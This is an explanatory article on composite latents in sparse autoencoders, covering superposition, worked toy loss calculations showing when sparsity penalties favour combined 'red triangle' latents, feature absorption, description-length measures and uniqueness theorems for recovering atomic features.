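# Composite latents in sparse dictionaries: when co-occurring features are encoded as one unit

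## What sparse dictionaries are and what makes a latent composite

A sparse dictionary is a list of directions that researchers fit to a neural network's internal activity so that adding a few of them together reproduces the activity at any one moment. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to break neural networks into parts people can understand, use these dictionaries to look for the properties a network represents, such as that a word is French or that a passage is computer code. Ideally, each dictionary entry, called a latent, matches one property. Some latents instead match a combination, such as "red triangle", even though "red" and "triangle" are separate in the data or the network. These are composite latents, and researchers disagree about whether the fitting procedure creates them or the network itself uses such combinations.

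### Activations, features and superposition

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called an activation vector. This vector can be taken from the outputs of the layer's neurons or from the residual stream, the running total to which each layer adds its result.

Interpreting a language model by reading its neurons one by one mostly fails, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on Korean text, web requests, academic citations and English dialogue. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a unit that responds to one coherent thing monosemantic.

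Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, offered an explanation that most later work on dictionaries takes for granted. On their account a feature, meaning a property that the network represents, corresponds to a direction in the space of activation vectors and not to a neuron. An activation vector x is then a weighted sum,

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

where vᵢ is the direction of feature i and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. Most of the aᵢ are zero on any given token, because most properties are absent from most text. A space of n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but for many more that are nearly at right angles, so a network can represent more features than it has dimensions. This is superposition. It has a cost, since each active feature looks like a faint activation of its neighbours, and the cost is small as long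 as few features are active together.

Elhage and colleagues showed superposition in a small network that had to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network gave the two most important ones perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When the features were rare, it stored more of them, in overlapping directions. They noted that it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. If it does, polysemantic neurons are to be expected, and the search should be for the features' directions.

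### The sparse autoencoder

The usual tool for that search is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network with a single hidden layer that is typically much wider than the vector it reads. Each hidden unit is a latent. The encoder computes an activation value for every latent, and the decoder adds up the latents' directions in those proportions:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

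ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, which turns a latent off. The vector eᵢ holds the encoder weights of latent i, cᵢ works as its threshold, and b is a constant offset. The vector dᵢ is the latent's decoder direction, and m, the number of latents, is the dictionary width. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs with widths from 512 to 131,072 on 8 billion vectors of 512 numbers each.

Training adjusts all these weights to make a loss small:

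loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (f₁(x) + f₂(x) + … + fₘ(x))

The squared distance measures how far the reconstruction x̂ is from x. The sum of activation values is the L1 penalty, and λ sets its weight relative to reconstruction error. Some sparsity constraint is necessary because a dictionary with more directions than dimensions can write the same vector in infinitely many ways, and sparsity selects one of them. Researchers also commonly fix each decoder direction at length one, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making activation values tiny and decoder vectors very long.

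Later designs fix the number of active latents, the L0, instead of penalising the sum of their activations. A TopK SAE keeps the k largest activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. A BatchTopK SAE applies the limit across a batch of tokens, so L0 averages k per token, but complicated tokens can use more latents than simple ones.

Neither part of the loss measures what the network does with x afterwards. Bricken and colleagues do not use a latent's downstream effects in training, so those effects can serve as an independent check on the result. Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, call the sparsity term a proxy for interpretability and note that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the model's behaviour. A low loss therefore shows that the dictionary describes the activations accurately with few active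 latents, but not whether the network computes with the same units.

### Eight latents or fifteen

The standard illustration comes from *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), an informal note on how neurons might encode coloured shapes, with examples borrowed from a 1989 paper by Thorpe. It uses five colours (white, red, green, blue, black) and three shapes (circle, triangle, square). Olah discusses neurons, but the example applies directly to latents.

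A factored code has one latent per colour and one per shape, eight in total, and a red triangle activates two of them. A combined code has one latent per combination of colour and shape, fifteen in total, and a red triangle activates only one. The difference in the number of latents grows quickly as attributes are added. With four sizes, the factored code would need 12 latents and the combined code 60. But because the combined code has fewer latents active at a time, a training objective that rewards sparsity can favour it.

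The combined code uses more latents, but it can do things that the factored code cannot. It can represent a red circle next to a blue square, whereas the factored code shows only that red, blue, circle and square are all present, not which color goes with which shape. A neuron in the next layer can also take a weighted sum of the combined code and respond to black circles and white triangles while ignoring black triangles and white circles. No weighted sum over the eight factored latents can do this, because the two wanted pairs contain the same four parts as the two unwanted pairs, so their sums add up to the same total. A network might therefore have good reason to use a combined code itself, in which case a dictionary with fifteen latents would be the accurate one.

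Olah warns that a successful probe for "red" doesn't show which of the two codes a model uses. A linear probe is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a chosen property. It would easily detect "red" in the combined code by adding up the three red units, yet Olah thinks it wrong to say that code has a red feature.

### Composite direction and conjunctive firing

The encoder determines when a latent fires and the decoder determines what it contributes, and a latent can be composite in either respect. It has a composite direction if its decoder direction is close to a sparse sum of other features' directions, such as "red" plus "triangle". It has conjunctive firing if it is active only when several features are present together.

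Suppose a network writes "red" as the vector (1, 0) and "triangle" as (0, 1), so that a red triangle is (1, 1). Give a latent the encoder weights (1, 1) and the threshold term −1. It outputs 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 on a red triangle and 0 on red alone or triangle alone. With a decoder direction along (1, 1), it reconstructs the red triangle by itself. Till (2024) points out in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* that the combined direction is in the decoder, while the selectivity comes from the encoder. The encoder also has to keep the plain "red" latent off when the combined latent is on, which requires a negative weight. For example, encoder weights of (1, −1) give 1 on red alone and 0 on a red triangle.

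The "red triangle" latent of the combined code is thus composite in both senses. The best-known composite latent in a language model is composite only in its direction. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, found a latent for Einstein whose decoder direction breaks down into parts such as "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". If its label is right, the latent fires on Einstein but not on other famous German scientists such as Max Planck, so it does not fire on the conjunction of those parts.

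*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) documents a similar case in more detail. In an SAE for Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google, one latent fires on the word "short", but its decoder direction also has a component of the feature "starts with S". Its cosine similarity to the direction that a probe finds for this feature is only 0.12, about a fifth of the value for the SAE's main "starts with S" latent. However, the "short" latent fires about five times as strongly on this word as the main latent does on other S-words, so it adds a similar amount of "starts with S" to the residual stream. Switching the latent off made the model much worse at naming the word's first letter. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the latent, switching it off made no significant difference. A latent with one simple firing condition can therefore carry a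 second feature that the model relies on, even if its cosine similarity to that feature's direction is small.

A latent can also fire only on a conjunction without having a composite direction. For example, a vision model might learn that red triangles on roadsides mean danger, and represent "warning sign" along a third direction at right angles to both "red" and "triangle". A latent for that direction could fire only when red and triangle occur together, even though no sum of the "red" and "triangle" directions would produce its direction. This latent represents a conjunctive feature, which the model computes in addition to the parts.

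Researchers can look for composite directions using only the SAE's weights, but they have to look at inputs to detect conjunctive firing. A result about one is therefore weak evidence about the other, and much of the literature uses "composite", "composed" or "not atomic" without specifying which property is meant.

### What composite latents are not

A conjunctive latent fires only when two things occur together, whereas a polysemantic latent fires on either of two unrelated things. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a polysemantic latent that responds to mentions of Socrates and to mentions of Los Angeles. Someone who looks through the inputs that activate this latent will notice that the two topics don't belong together, but the inputs that activate a "red triangle" latent seem to share a single concept. Researchers usually judge a dictionary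 by checking its latents for monosemanticity, and composite latents will tend to pass these checks.

Feature splitting occurs when a wider dictionary has several narrow latents in place of one broad latent. It is a relation between dictionaries, whereas a latent is composite within a single dictionary. In the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, a single latent for base64 (a way of encoding data as text) at width 512 was replaced at width 4,096 by three, which fired mainly on letters, on digits, and on strings that encode ordinary text. Splitting and combination can overlap. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose is both a narrower version of "the" and a combination of "the" with a mathematical context. Till suspected that much apparent splitting is really combination. Leask and colleagues later found latents in wide SAEs that lie close to several latents of a narrower one, which is hard to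 explain if splitting is simply one latent dividing.

In feature absorption, a general latent fails to fire where a more specific latent fires. "Composite" here describes the specific latent, which takes over the missing direction. In the Gemma example, the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", and the "short" latent supplies the S-component instead. Chanin and colleagues trace absorption to hierarchy, where one feature never occurs without the other. Every instance of "short", for example, starts with S. Colours and shapes are not hierarchical in this way, since each can occur without the other.

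### The claim at stake and its first critics

Much of the interest in SAEs rests on the strong claim that their latents are the atomic units in which a network computes. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an SAE of unlimited width would return an idealised set of "true features", but they declined to say whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are a convenient description. Leask and colleagues stated the claim most precisely, in terms of canonical units that would be unique, complete and atomic (not made up of smaller components).

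A latent can be atomic in the dictionary, meaning its direction does not decompose into the directions of other latents, or atomic in the model's computation, meaning the network reads and uses it as a single piece. Till's definition of a true feature required both indivisibility and a causal role in the network. Other definitions require less. Zhang and Wang count a unit as atomic when an explanation stops at it within a chosen explanatory interface, and they state that meeting their criteria is not enough for causal use. The evidence for "more atomic" latents in *MetaSAEs* (2026) is how often latents fire together and how well automatic descriptions predict their firing, so it also concerns the dictionary.

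Bricken and colleagues questioned whether latents are atomic in October 2023, four months before Till's post of February 2024, where accounts of the doubt usually begin. One of their SAEs had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to "the", each in a different context, and they wondered whether the L1 penalty was pushing towards such combined codes. They leaned towards thinking that the model does use combined codes to some extent. If it represented "the" and a physics context separately, it could predict the next word only by adding together the words likely after "the" and the words likely in physics. A unit for the pair allows a sharper prediction. Till took the opposite side, arguing that the penalty favours common combinations whether or not the model has units for them, and that a dictionary of limited width may then leave out rare features. In March 2024 Anders, Neo and colleagues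 tested the idea in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* and reported SAEs that learned the combinations, although one author soon conceded that the true features of their first data set were not the ones they had claimed.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) followed in July with *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Later papers, including those of Leask and colleagues and of Martin-Linares and Ling, cite it for the sparsity argument, but its own argument is about the network. If a network combines features through certain mathematical operations, m basic features could produce as many as m² directions in the activations, and a dictionary would then find combinations that the network itself contains. The paper's example is the SAEs of Bricken and colleagues, which have one latent for prepositions in scientific writing and another for prepositions in discussions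 of poetry, but none for English prepositions in general. Many combinations would also be too rare in the training text for an SAE to pick up. Wattenberg and Viégas still saw some hope that a principled way of factoring such latents could recover the basic features and organize a sprawling catalogue.

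## Why a sparsity penalty can favour one combined latent over two separate ones

Whether an SAE learns a "red triangle" latent depends on whether using it gives a lower training loss than using separate "red" and "triangle" latents. In small cases, both losses are easy to calculate by hand.

### The cost of one red triangle

Let "red" be the direction (1, 0) and "triangle" the direction (0, 1). An input that contains red with strength a and triangle with strength b is then the vector (a, b). The factored code reconstructs it exactly by setting the "red" latent to a and the "triangle" latent to b. This code has an L1 of a + b and an L0 of 2.

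The combined latent's decoder direction has length one and points halfway between the two feature directions, so it is (0.71, 0.71). If both features have strength a, an activation of 1.41a reproduces the input exactly. The combined code then has an L1 of 1.41a and an L0 of 1, compared with 2a and 2 for the factored code. Its L1 is lower because the longest side of a right-angled triangle is shorter than the other two sides added together.

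Now suppose that red is stronger than triangle. The combined latent at 1.41b supplies (b, b), and the "red" latent has to supply the remaining a − b. The total is

1.41b + (a − b) = a + 0.41b

This is 0.59b less than the factored code's a + b, where b is the smaller strength. For a = 3 and b = 1, L1 falls from 4 to 3.41. L0 stays at 2, since two latents are active in either code. Leaving out the remainder would reduce L0 to 1 but introduce error. The combined latent alone misses 10% of the squared length of the input (2, 1) and 20% of that of (3, 1).

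### L1 penalties and fixed budgets

Under an L1 penalty, a combined latent can lower the penalty whenever two features occur together, whatever their relative strengths. A TopK SAE does not penalise active latents, but limits their number to k. If k is at least the number of features present, the factored code already reconstructs the input perfectly, so a combined latent cannot reduce the error. If k is smaller, the SAE has to leave something out, and a latent that covers two features at once reduces the error.

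Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, analysed the smallest case, with two features, two latents and only one latent allowed to fire. Suppose, for example, that red occurs alone on 40% of inputs, red and triangle occur together on another 40%, and the rest are empty, with all strengths equal to 1. Separate latents lose one of the two features on every red triangle, for an average squared error of 0.4. A dictionary with one latent for "red" and one for "red triangle" makes no error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when the allowed L0 is below the true number of active features, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the error, so training moves away from it even if it starts there. In synthetic data with 50 features, about 11 active at a time, they allowed an SAE only 5 active latents. The trained SAE mixed the features together and had a squared error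 of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true features.

How much this matters for TopK SAEs in use depends on whether their budgets are too small. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that the right L0 is around 200 for SAEs with 32,768 latents on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, and found that public SAEs very often have an L0 below 100. Their estimate is based on how much the decoder directions overlap. For Gemma, that measure is nearly flat over a wide range of L0, so it is better at ruling out a budget that is far too low than at finding the correct one. Still, in a separate test, the SAEs were best at detecting known concepts from a few latents at about the same L0.

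A third design, the JumpReLU SAE, gives each latent its own firing threshold. In the version that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso train, the penalty on a latent levels off as its activation grows, so it is close to a fixed penalty per active latent. When two features occur together, a combined latent incurs this penalty once instead of twice, provided that the features' strengths keep a fixed ratio.

The sparsity penalty can also work against mixing. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied SAEs with too few latents to give every feature its own. In one test, a second feature occurred on 20% of the inputs that contained the first feature and on 10% of those that did not. With an L1 weight of 0.001, the SAE mixed the second feature into the first one's latent, but with a weight of 0.1 it learned the first feature cleanly. The mixed latent also fires when the second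 feature occurs alone, which increases the penalty. In this test, the pressure to mix came from the reconstruction error. A combined latent lowers the penalty only when it replaces two latents that would otherwise both be on, so the penalty can favour combining only if the dictionary has room for the separate latents.

### How common a pair must be to displace a rare feature

In *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, Till considers a network with three orthogonal features. Features 1 and 2 are common and often occur together, while feature 3 is rare. An SAE with only three latents could learn one for each feature, or it could learn feature 1, feature 2 and their combination, leaving no latent for feature 3.

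Till made the argument without numbers. This example adds them, using the loss from the previous section with all strengths equal to 1 and an L1 weight λ of 0.2. If a latent points exactly at an input of length m, the loss is (m − f)² + λf, where f is the latent's activation. The loss is lowest at f = m − λ/2, slightly below the true value, because reducing f slightly from m lowers the penalty by more than it raises the squared error. This effect is called shrinkage. The remaining loss is λm − λ²/4.

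For a single feature, m = 1 and the loss is 0.2 − 0.01 = 0.19. For the pair, the loss is 0.38 with separate latents, while the combined latent has m = 1.41 and a loss of 0.283 − 0.01 = 0.273. A feature with no latent adds its full squared length, which is 1, to the loss.

| Input | Latents for 1, 2 and 3 | Latents for 1, 2 and the pair |
|---|---|---|
| Feature 1 or 2 alone | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| Features 1 and 2 together | 0.38 | 0.273 |
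| Feature 3 alone | 0.19 | 1 |

The combined dictionary lowers the loss by 0.107 each time the pair occurs and raises it by 0.81 each time feature 3 occurs. It has the lower loss once the pair is more than 0.81 / 0.107, or about 7.6, times as frequent as feature 3. For example, if 10 of 1,000 inputs contain feature 3, the combined dictionary adds 8.1 to the loss on those inputs. If 70 inputs contain the pair, it removes 7.5 and is worse overall, and if 80 do, it removes 8.6 and is better. Inputs that contain all three features don't change the threshold, because feature 3 is at right angles to the others and its effect on the loss adds to theirs.

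For any other penalty weight, the threshold is

(1 − λ/2)² / (0.586λ − λ²/4)

This gives about 3.3 for λ = 0.4, 16 for λ = 0.1 and 33 for λ = 0.05. A weaker penalty raises this threshold without removing it, and a ratio of 33 is not extreme for text features, some of which are far more common than others. Till doubted that any penalty weight avoids combinations and still gives sparse codes. The threshold is lower when the rare feature is weak. If feature 3 has strength 0.5, leaving it out adds only 0.16 to the loss per occurrence, and the pair needs to be just 1.5 times as frequent, so features that are both rare and weak are the first to be left out.

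The SAE could instead learn latents for feature 1, the pair and feature 3, so that feature 2 is represented only as part of the pair. It would then use the pair latent as an imperfect substitute whenever feature 2 occurs alone, which adds 0.44 to the loss each time compared with having a separate latent for feature 2. This dictionary is better than the one with the pair but no latent for feature 3 if feature 2 occurs alone less than about 1.8 times as often as feature 3 occurs.

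A fourth latent would restore feature 3 if features 1 and 2 always occur in the same proportion. Till argued that if the proportion varies, the SAE may instead use the extra latent for a second combination, such as pairs where feature 1 is twice as strong. This is possible but less likely than the original displacement, based on the numbers here. Even with the best possible activations, such a latent would save only 0.034 per pair over the existing combined latent, so these uneven pairs would have to be about 24 times as frequent as feature 3 for it to save more in total than a latent for feature 3.

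### What the encoder has to do

The combined code saves anything only if the encoder keeps the plain latents off, with negative weights like those in the previous section. A commenter on Till's post wrote down a full set for strengths of 1:

| Latent | Weights | Threshold term | Red alone (1, 0) | Red triangle (1, 1) | Triangle alone (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red only | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
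| Red triangle | (1, 1) | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Triangle only | (−1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Exactly one latent fires on each input. An ordinary SAE encoder can reach the losses above, because multiplying the weights and threshold term by 0.9 for the two plain latents and by 1.31 for the combined one gives the shrunken activations used to calculate those losses.

The encoder can't detect a conjunction cleanly when feature strengths vary widely. With a weight of 1 on each feature and a bias of −1, red alone at strength 2 activates the "red triangle" latent at 2 − 1 = 1, the same as a red triangle with both features at strength 1. Different weights would not help, because the point (1, 1) lies halfway between (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a latent that is off at two points is also off everywhere on the line between them. Any latent that detects red triangles at strength 1 must therefore also fire on either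 red alone or triangle alone at strength 2. Clean detection is possible only if the features are never more than about twice as strong alone as they are together. Till assumed roughly fixed proportions for simplicity, but the size of the sparsity gain depends on some regularity of this kind.

### "The" in mathematical prose

Till used this argument to reinterpret the "the" latents of Bricken and colleagues. Their SAE with 512 latents has one for "the" in mathematical prose, while their SAE with 16,384 latents has narrower ones, including one for "the" in machine learning and one for "the" in abstract algebra and topology. On Till's reading, the network represents "the token is 'the'", "this is mathematics" and "the topic is topology" as separate features, and the SAE adds them together. A narrow SAE learns the most common combination, "the" with mathematics. A wider SAE has room for the triple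 of "the", mathematics and topology, which has an L1 of 1.73 with one latent and 3 with three if each feature has strength 1. If the combinations eventually cover every context in which "the" occurs, a plain "the" latent has nothing left to reconstruct, and the SAE may not learn one.

This would also explain why related latents point in similar directions. If the directions for "the", "mathematics" and "physics" are all at right angles to one another, the latents for "the" in mathematics and "the" in physics still have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both include the direction for "the". Bricken and colleagues explained the same clusters differently. They conjectured that the network itself has many closely related features, packed tightly together because they lead to similar predictions, and that a small dictionary summarises them.

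"Towards Monosemanticity" cites the narrower effects of narrow latents as evidence that they reflect the network. The general latent for "the" in mathematics raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while the algebra and topology latent raises "quotient" and "subgroup". But a composite direction would also have these narrower effects. In the paper's one-layer model, a latent's effect on the output is close to linear, so the sum of the "the" and "topology" directions raises the words that either part raises. "Quotient" and "subgroup" are nouns as well as topology words, so they would come out near the top even if the network had only the two separate features.

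Bricken and colleagues also noticed that some latents in a wider dictionary seem to come from several latents in a narrower one, as Leask and colleagues later reported. That fits Till's reading somewhat better. Till suggested testing this directly by training an SAE with an added penalty that pushes decoder directions towards right angles, then checking whether the composite direction is roughly the sum of the part directions the SAE finds.

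### Counting latents

With n colours and n shapes, the factored code needs 2n latents and the combined code needs n². Both need 4 when n is 2, but when n is 10 they need 20 and 100. Anders, Neo and colleagues point out that their toy experiment used n = 2, where the combined code needs no extra latents and the L1 penalty alone can determine which code the SAE learns. They expect SAEs to find the separate features when n is large, because each pair then becomes rare compared with its parts. If all pairs are equally common, each colour appears in one input in n and each pair in one in n².

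But limited width discourages combinations only while latents are scarce. Suppose there are 10 colours and 10 shapes and the SAE has 60 latents. Twenty latents can represent all the parts. Under an L1 penalty, each of the other 40 can still lower the loss by representing a common pair. At λ = 0.2 and unit strengths, the reduction is the same 0.107 per occurrence as before. An SAE with more latents than there are features should therefore learn some combinations, as long as its encoder can keep the single-feature latents off when a combined one is active. Widening the SAE further leaves more latents free to represent combinations.

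An SAE of any width needs two latents to represent a pair of hierarchical features such as "short" and "starts with S", whether it keeps them separate or lets the "short" latent absorb the S-component. Absorption lowers both L1 and L0 because only one latent is active on "short". Chanin and colleagues therefore attribute feature absorption to optimising for sparsity.

### Unlimited width

With unlimited latents and no penalty on dictionary width, the lowest loss would come from a dictionary with one latent for every input direction in the data. Decoder directions have length one, so the activations in any exact reconstruction of an input must add up to at least the input's length. One latent that points straight at the input reaches this minimum with an L0 of 1. A factored code for nine equally strong features at right angles has an L1 three times as large.

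A commenter on Till's post raised this limit and called it maximal feature splitting. A dictionary at this limit reconstructs perfectly and is as sparse as possible, but it discards all the structure in the data. Till replied that a real SAE might not get there, because an encoder with one hidden layer can't stop a latent from firing on nearby inputs unless all inputs have the same length. With equal lengths, the threshold can be set so that only an input in exactly the latent's direction reaches it. With varying lengths, a longer input in a slightly different direction can also pass the threshold.

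The commenter did not think the problem ruled out SAEs in practice. The extreme case requires exponentially many latents, and too much splitting may be less harmful than too little, because researchers can still trace computations through split features. Till mostly agreed but repeated that rare features might be missing altogether, even from the combinations.

The limit is a problem for the conjecture of Bricken and colleagues that an unlimited dictionary would return the true features, because the loss alone would not select them. If very wide SAEs do converge on something like true features, other constraints must be responsible, such as what the encoder can compute or how training proceeds.

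### Counting bits

L1 and L0 do not charge for the size of the dictionary from which the active latents are chosen. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, propose a measure that does. They treat an SAE as a way of sending activations to someone who already has the decoder, and they prefer the SAE that needs the fewest bits for a given reconstruction error. This is the minimum description length principle. For each active latent, the sender has to transmit its value, which takes B bits, and its position in the dictionary, which takes log₂ D bits for a dictionary of width D. The total is at most about

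L0 × (B + log₂ D)

For a public SAE on GPT-2, a small language model from OpenAI, L0 is 65 and D is 25,000. With B = 7, this gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the model's 768 raw activation values takes 5,376 bits. A dictionary with one entry for every possible 128-token text is the opposite extreme. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this case, but they appear to have multiplied log₂ D by the 7 bits of precision instead of adding the two, as their formula does. The formula gives about 2,006 bits. The ordinary SAE still needs fewer, so the conclusion holds, but by a much smaller margin. The comparison also favours the SAE because its code is allowed some error, while the other two are exact.

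The same measure gives a threshold for combining two features. Suppose that each feature is either present or absent and that the sender encodes each latent separately. A combined code with three latents ("only A", "only B" and "both") always has a lower L0 than a factored code with two. Ayonrinde and colleagues show that the combined code takes fewer bits only if the features are sufficiently correlated. For example, if each feature is present on 10% of inputs, the factored code takes 0.938 bits per input. If the features are independent, they occur together on 1% of inputs and the combined code takes slightly more, 0.954 bits. If they occur together on 5% of inputs, it takes only 0.859 bits. In this example, the two codes break even when the features occur together about two and a half times as often as expected by chance.

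For Olah's five colours and three shapes, with all fifteen pairs equally likely, the combined code is shorter only if the encoding ignores the fact that every object has exactly one colour and one shape. If the encoding uses this fact, naming a pair takes log₂ 15 = 3.9 bits, the same as naming a colour and then a shape (2.3 + 1.6 bits). If the sender encodes each latent separately, as in the two-feature example, the factored code takes 6.4 bits and the combined code 5.3. The difference arises only because this method uses bits on impossible cases, such as an object that is both red and green, and the factored code uses more bits on them.

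With a code that avoids this waste, naming combinations saves bits only when some pairs are more common than the frequencies of their parts would predict. Take three colours and three shapes, all equally common, where each colour appears with its own particular shape 80% of the time and with each of the other two shapes 10% of the time. Naming colour and shape independently takes 3.2 bits, and naming the pair takes 2.5. By contrast, a combined latent lowers the L1 penalty by 0.59 times the smaller strength at every co-occurrence, including those that happen by chance, so a composite latent in an L1-trained SAE doesn't show that its parts are associated in the data.

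Ayonrinde and colleagues tried their measure on SAEs trained on MNIST, a data set of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths and L0s with the same reconstruction error. The widest and sparsest SAEs learned latents that looked like whole digits from the data set, and the narrowest learned small fragments. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes that many digits share. This is encouraging, but the inputs were images rather than a network's activations, and calling strokes the right parts is a human judgement.

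Bricken and colleagues had earlier considered a similar measure, the total information in the autoencoder and the data, but dropped it because it did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. SAEs with hundreds of active latents sometimes scored better than sparser ones because they reconstructed more accurately. Fixing the reconstruction error in advance avoids this problem, but requires training many SAEs to find some with matching error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso add that, for the same reason, the method can't be used to choose an L0 once the width is fixed.

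## Theorems on when the separate parts are recovered, with tests on embedding models

Suppose every red object in the data is a triangle, every triangle is red, and the two features always have the same strength. If "red" is (1, 0) and "triangle" is (0, 1), every activation vector is (a, a) for some strength a, and a single latent along (0.71, 0.71) reconstructs all of them perfectly. A network with only one feature, along that diagonal, would produce the same vectors. An SAE is trained only on these vectors, so no objective built from reconstruction error and sparsity can reveal that there are two features. The same holds for any other fixed ratio, such as red always being twice as strong as triangle.

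To recover the separate parts, an SAE needs inputs where one feature occurs without the other. Letting their proportion vary is not enough. Suppose both features are still always present, with strengths that vary independently between 1 and 2. Two latents along "red" and "triangle" reconstruct every input, but so do two latents along (2, 1) and (1, 2), because neither feature is ever more than twice as strong as the other. Both dictionaries use two active latents per input, so the TopK objective doesn't favour either. An L1 penalty favours the mixed pair, whose activations on the input (1, 1) add up to 1.49, compared with 2 for the separate latents.

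Classical theorems on dictionary learning guarantee a unique sparse code when the dictionary's directions are nearly perpendicular. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, explains that when directions overlap strongly, several sparse combinations can produce the same vector, and that this remains an unsolved problem for SAEs. One proposed remedy is to fine-tune the language model around a fixed SAE so that the model's activations become sparse sums of nearly perpendicular directions. This makes the parts recoverable, but in the fine-tuned model rather than the original.

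### A unique dictionary

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, assume that separate parts exist and ask what a sparse dictionary would then have to learn. Their postulate is that a model represents every text x as the vector

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + z_M(x)a_M

Each aᵢ is a unit vector, the strengths zᵢ are nonnegative, and at most K of the M strengths are nonzero for any text. Peng and colleagues call these features atoms. "Atomic" describes how the vectors decompose, not how the model computes or uses them.

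The postulate also requires that the strengths can be read back from the vector. In an earlier paper, *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same researchers treated this as a separate assumption, because a model could add features together linearly without later layers being able to retrieve them. The new paper secures it with a lower restricted isometry condition. For a dictionary B with at most k active latents, the condition is

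‖Bv‖ ≥ γ‖v‖ for every v with at most 2k nonzero entries

Here v is a list of coefficients, one per latent, Bv is the vector they produce, and γ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If two different codes with k active latents gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2k nonzero entries and B would map it to zero. The condition rules this out, so each vector has at most one code with k active latents.

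The uniqueness theorem also requires every set of K atoms to occur together on some inputs, with strengths that don't all fit into a finite number of lower-dimensional slices. For K = 2, this means the strengths of red and triangle can't all lie on a finite number of lines, so the theorem doesn't cover features that always occur in fixed proportions. Red must also occur with atoms other than triangle, so the theorem doesn't cover features that always occur together either.

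Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any other dictionary that satisfies the isometry condition and reproduces every f(x) exactly. If that dictionary has m latents and at most k active, it must be identical to the atoms, apart from their order, in any of these cases:

- m = M and k = K
- k < K, whatever the width
- m < M and k < 2K

The dictionary of atoms has M latents with K active, so the last two cases can't occur. Therefore, no exact dictionary has shorter descriptions than the atoms, and any exact dictionary with fewer than M latents must use at least 2K of them on some input. For example, if M is 100,000 and K is 32, an exact dictionary with 99,999 latents must use at least 64 on some input.

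### How the theorem excludes composites

The list of cases leaves out a dictionary that contains all the atoms and some composites as well. The isometry condition deals with many of these. Take a dictionary with perpendicular directions u and v and their normalised sum (u + v)/√2. The coefficients (1, 1, −√2) add up to

u + v − √2 · (u + v)/√2 = 0

The coefficient list has Euclidean norm 2, so the condition would require 0 ≥ 2γ, which is false for every positive γ. The condition covers lists with up to 2k nonzero entries, and this list has three, so the condition excludes this composite whenever k is at least 2. A sum of n atoms gives a list with n + 1 nonzero entries, so with k = 32 the condition excludes any composite of up to 63 atoms that are also in the dictionary.

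Peng and colleagues explain the intuition with an analogy to vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree by a sidewalk every day, and who may use only a few words, might coin "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, this person would need another word, "nosidewalk", and would have to say "nosidewalk sidewalktree". That is two words instead of one, and the vocabulary is no smaller than one with "tree" and "sidewalk". If sidewalk is the direction (1, 0) and tree is (0, 1), the isolated tree becomes 1.41 × (0.71, 0.71) + 1 × (−1, 0), so the L1 norm of its coefficients is 2.41 instead of 1.

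The example works because the vocabulary has only two words for the scene. With three, the speaker could keep "sidewalk", "tree" and "sidewalktree" and use the last one every morning. This is the combined code from the previous section, which lowers the training loss under an L1 penalty or a budget that is too small. The isometry condition rules it out by definition, but SAE training does not enforce that condition. Peng and colleagues' loss combines the squared error with a term that revives latents that have stopped firing, and neither term penalises a latent for being the sum of two others. The theorem therefore does not settle whether an SAE with more latents than atoms would fill the spare ones with composites.

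The postulate also assumes that the network does not use "red", "triangle" and their sum as three separate features. The "warning sign" feature from the first section has its own perpendicular direction, so it would satisfy the isometry condition and count as another atom. But it never occurs without red and triangle, so the data would not be rich and Theorem 1 would not apply.

### Dictionaries that are too small

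Real SAEs probably have fewer latents than the network has features, and they reconstruct only approximately. Theorem 2, which Peng and colleagues call the recovery principle, covers this case. It applies to dictionaries with m < M latents, at most K of them active, that satisfy the isometry condition and have a squared error within a constant factor of the lowest possible. It also requires that, among the data points where one atom is present, any other atom is absent from at least a fixed fraction, and that the strengths are spread over their whole range.

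Let pᵢ be the fraction of inputs that contain atom i, and let T(m) be the sum of these fractions over all atoms except the m most common. The dictionary then recovers every atom for which

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

where C does not depend on m or M. Recovery means that some latent points in almost the same direction as the atom and fires on almost the same inputs. Widening the dictionary shrinks T(m), so the guarantee extends to rarer atoms while the common ones stay.

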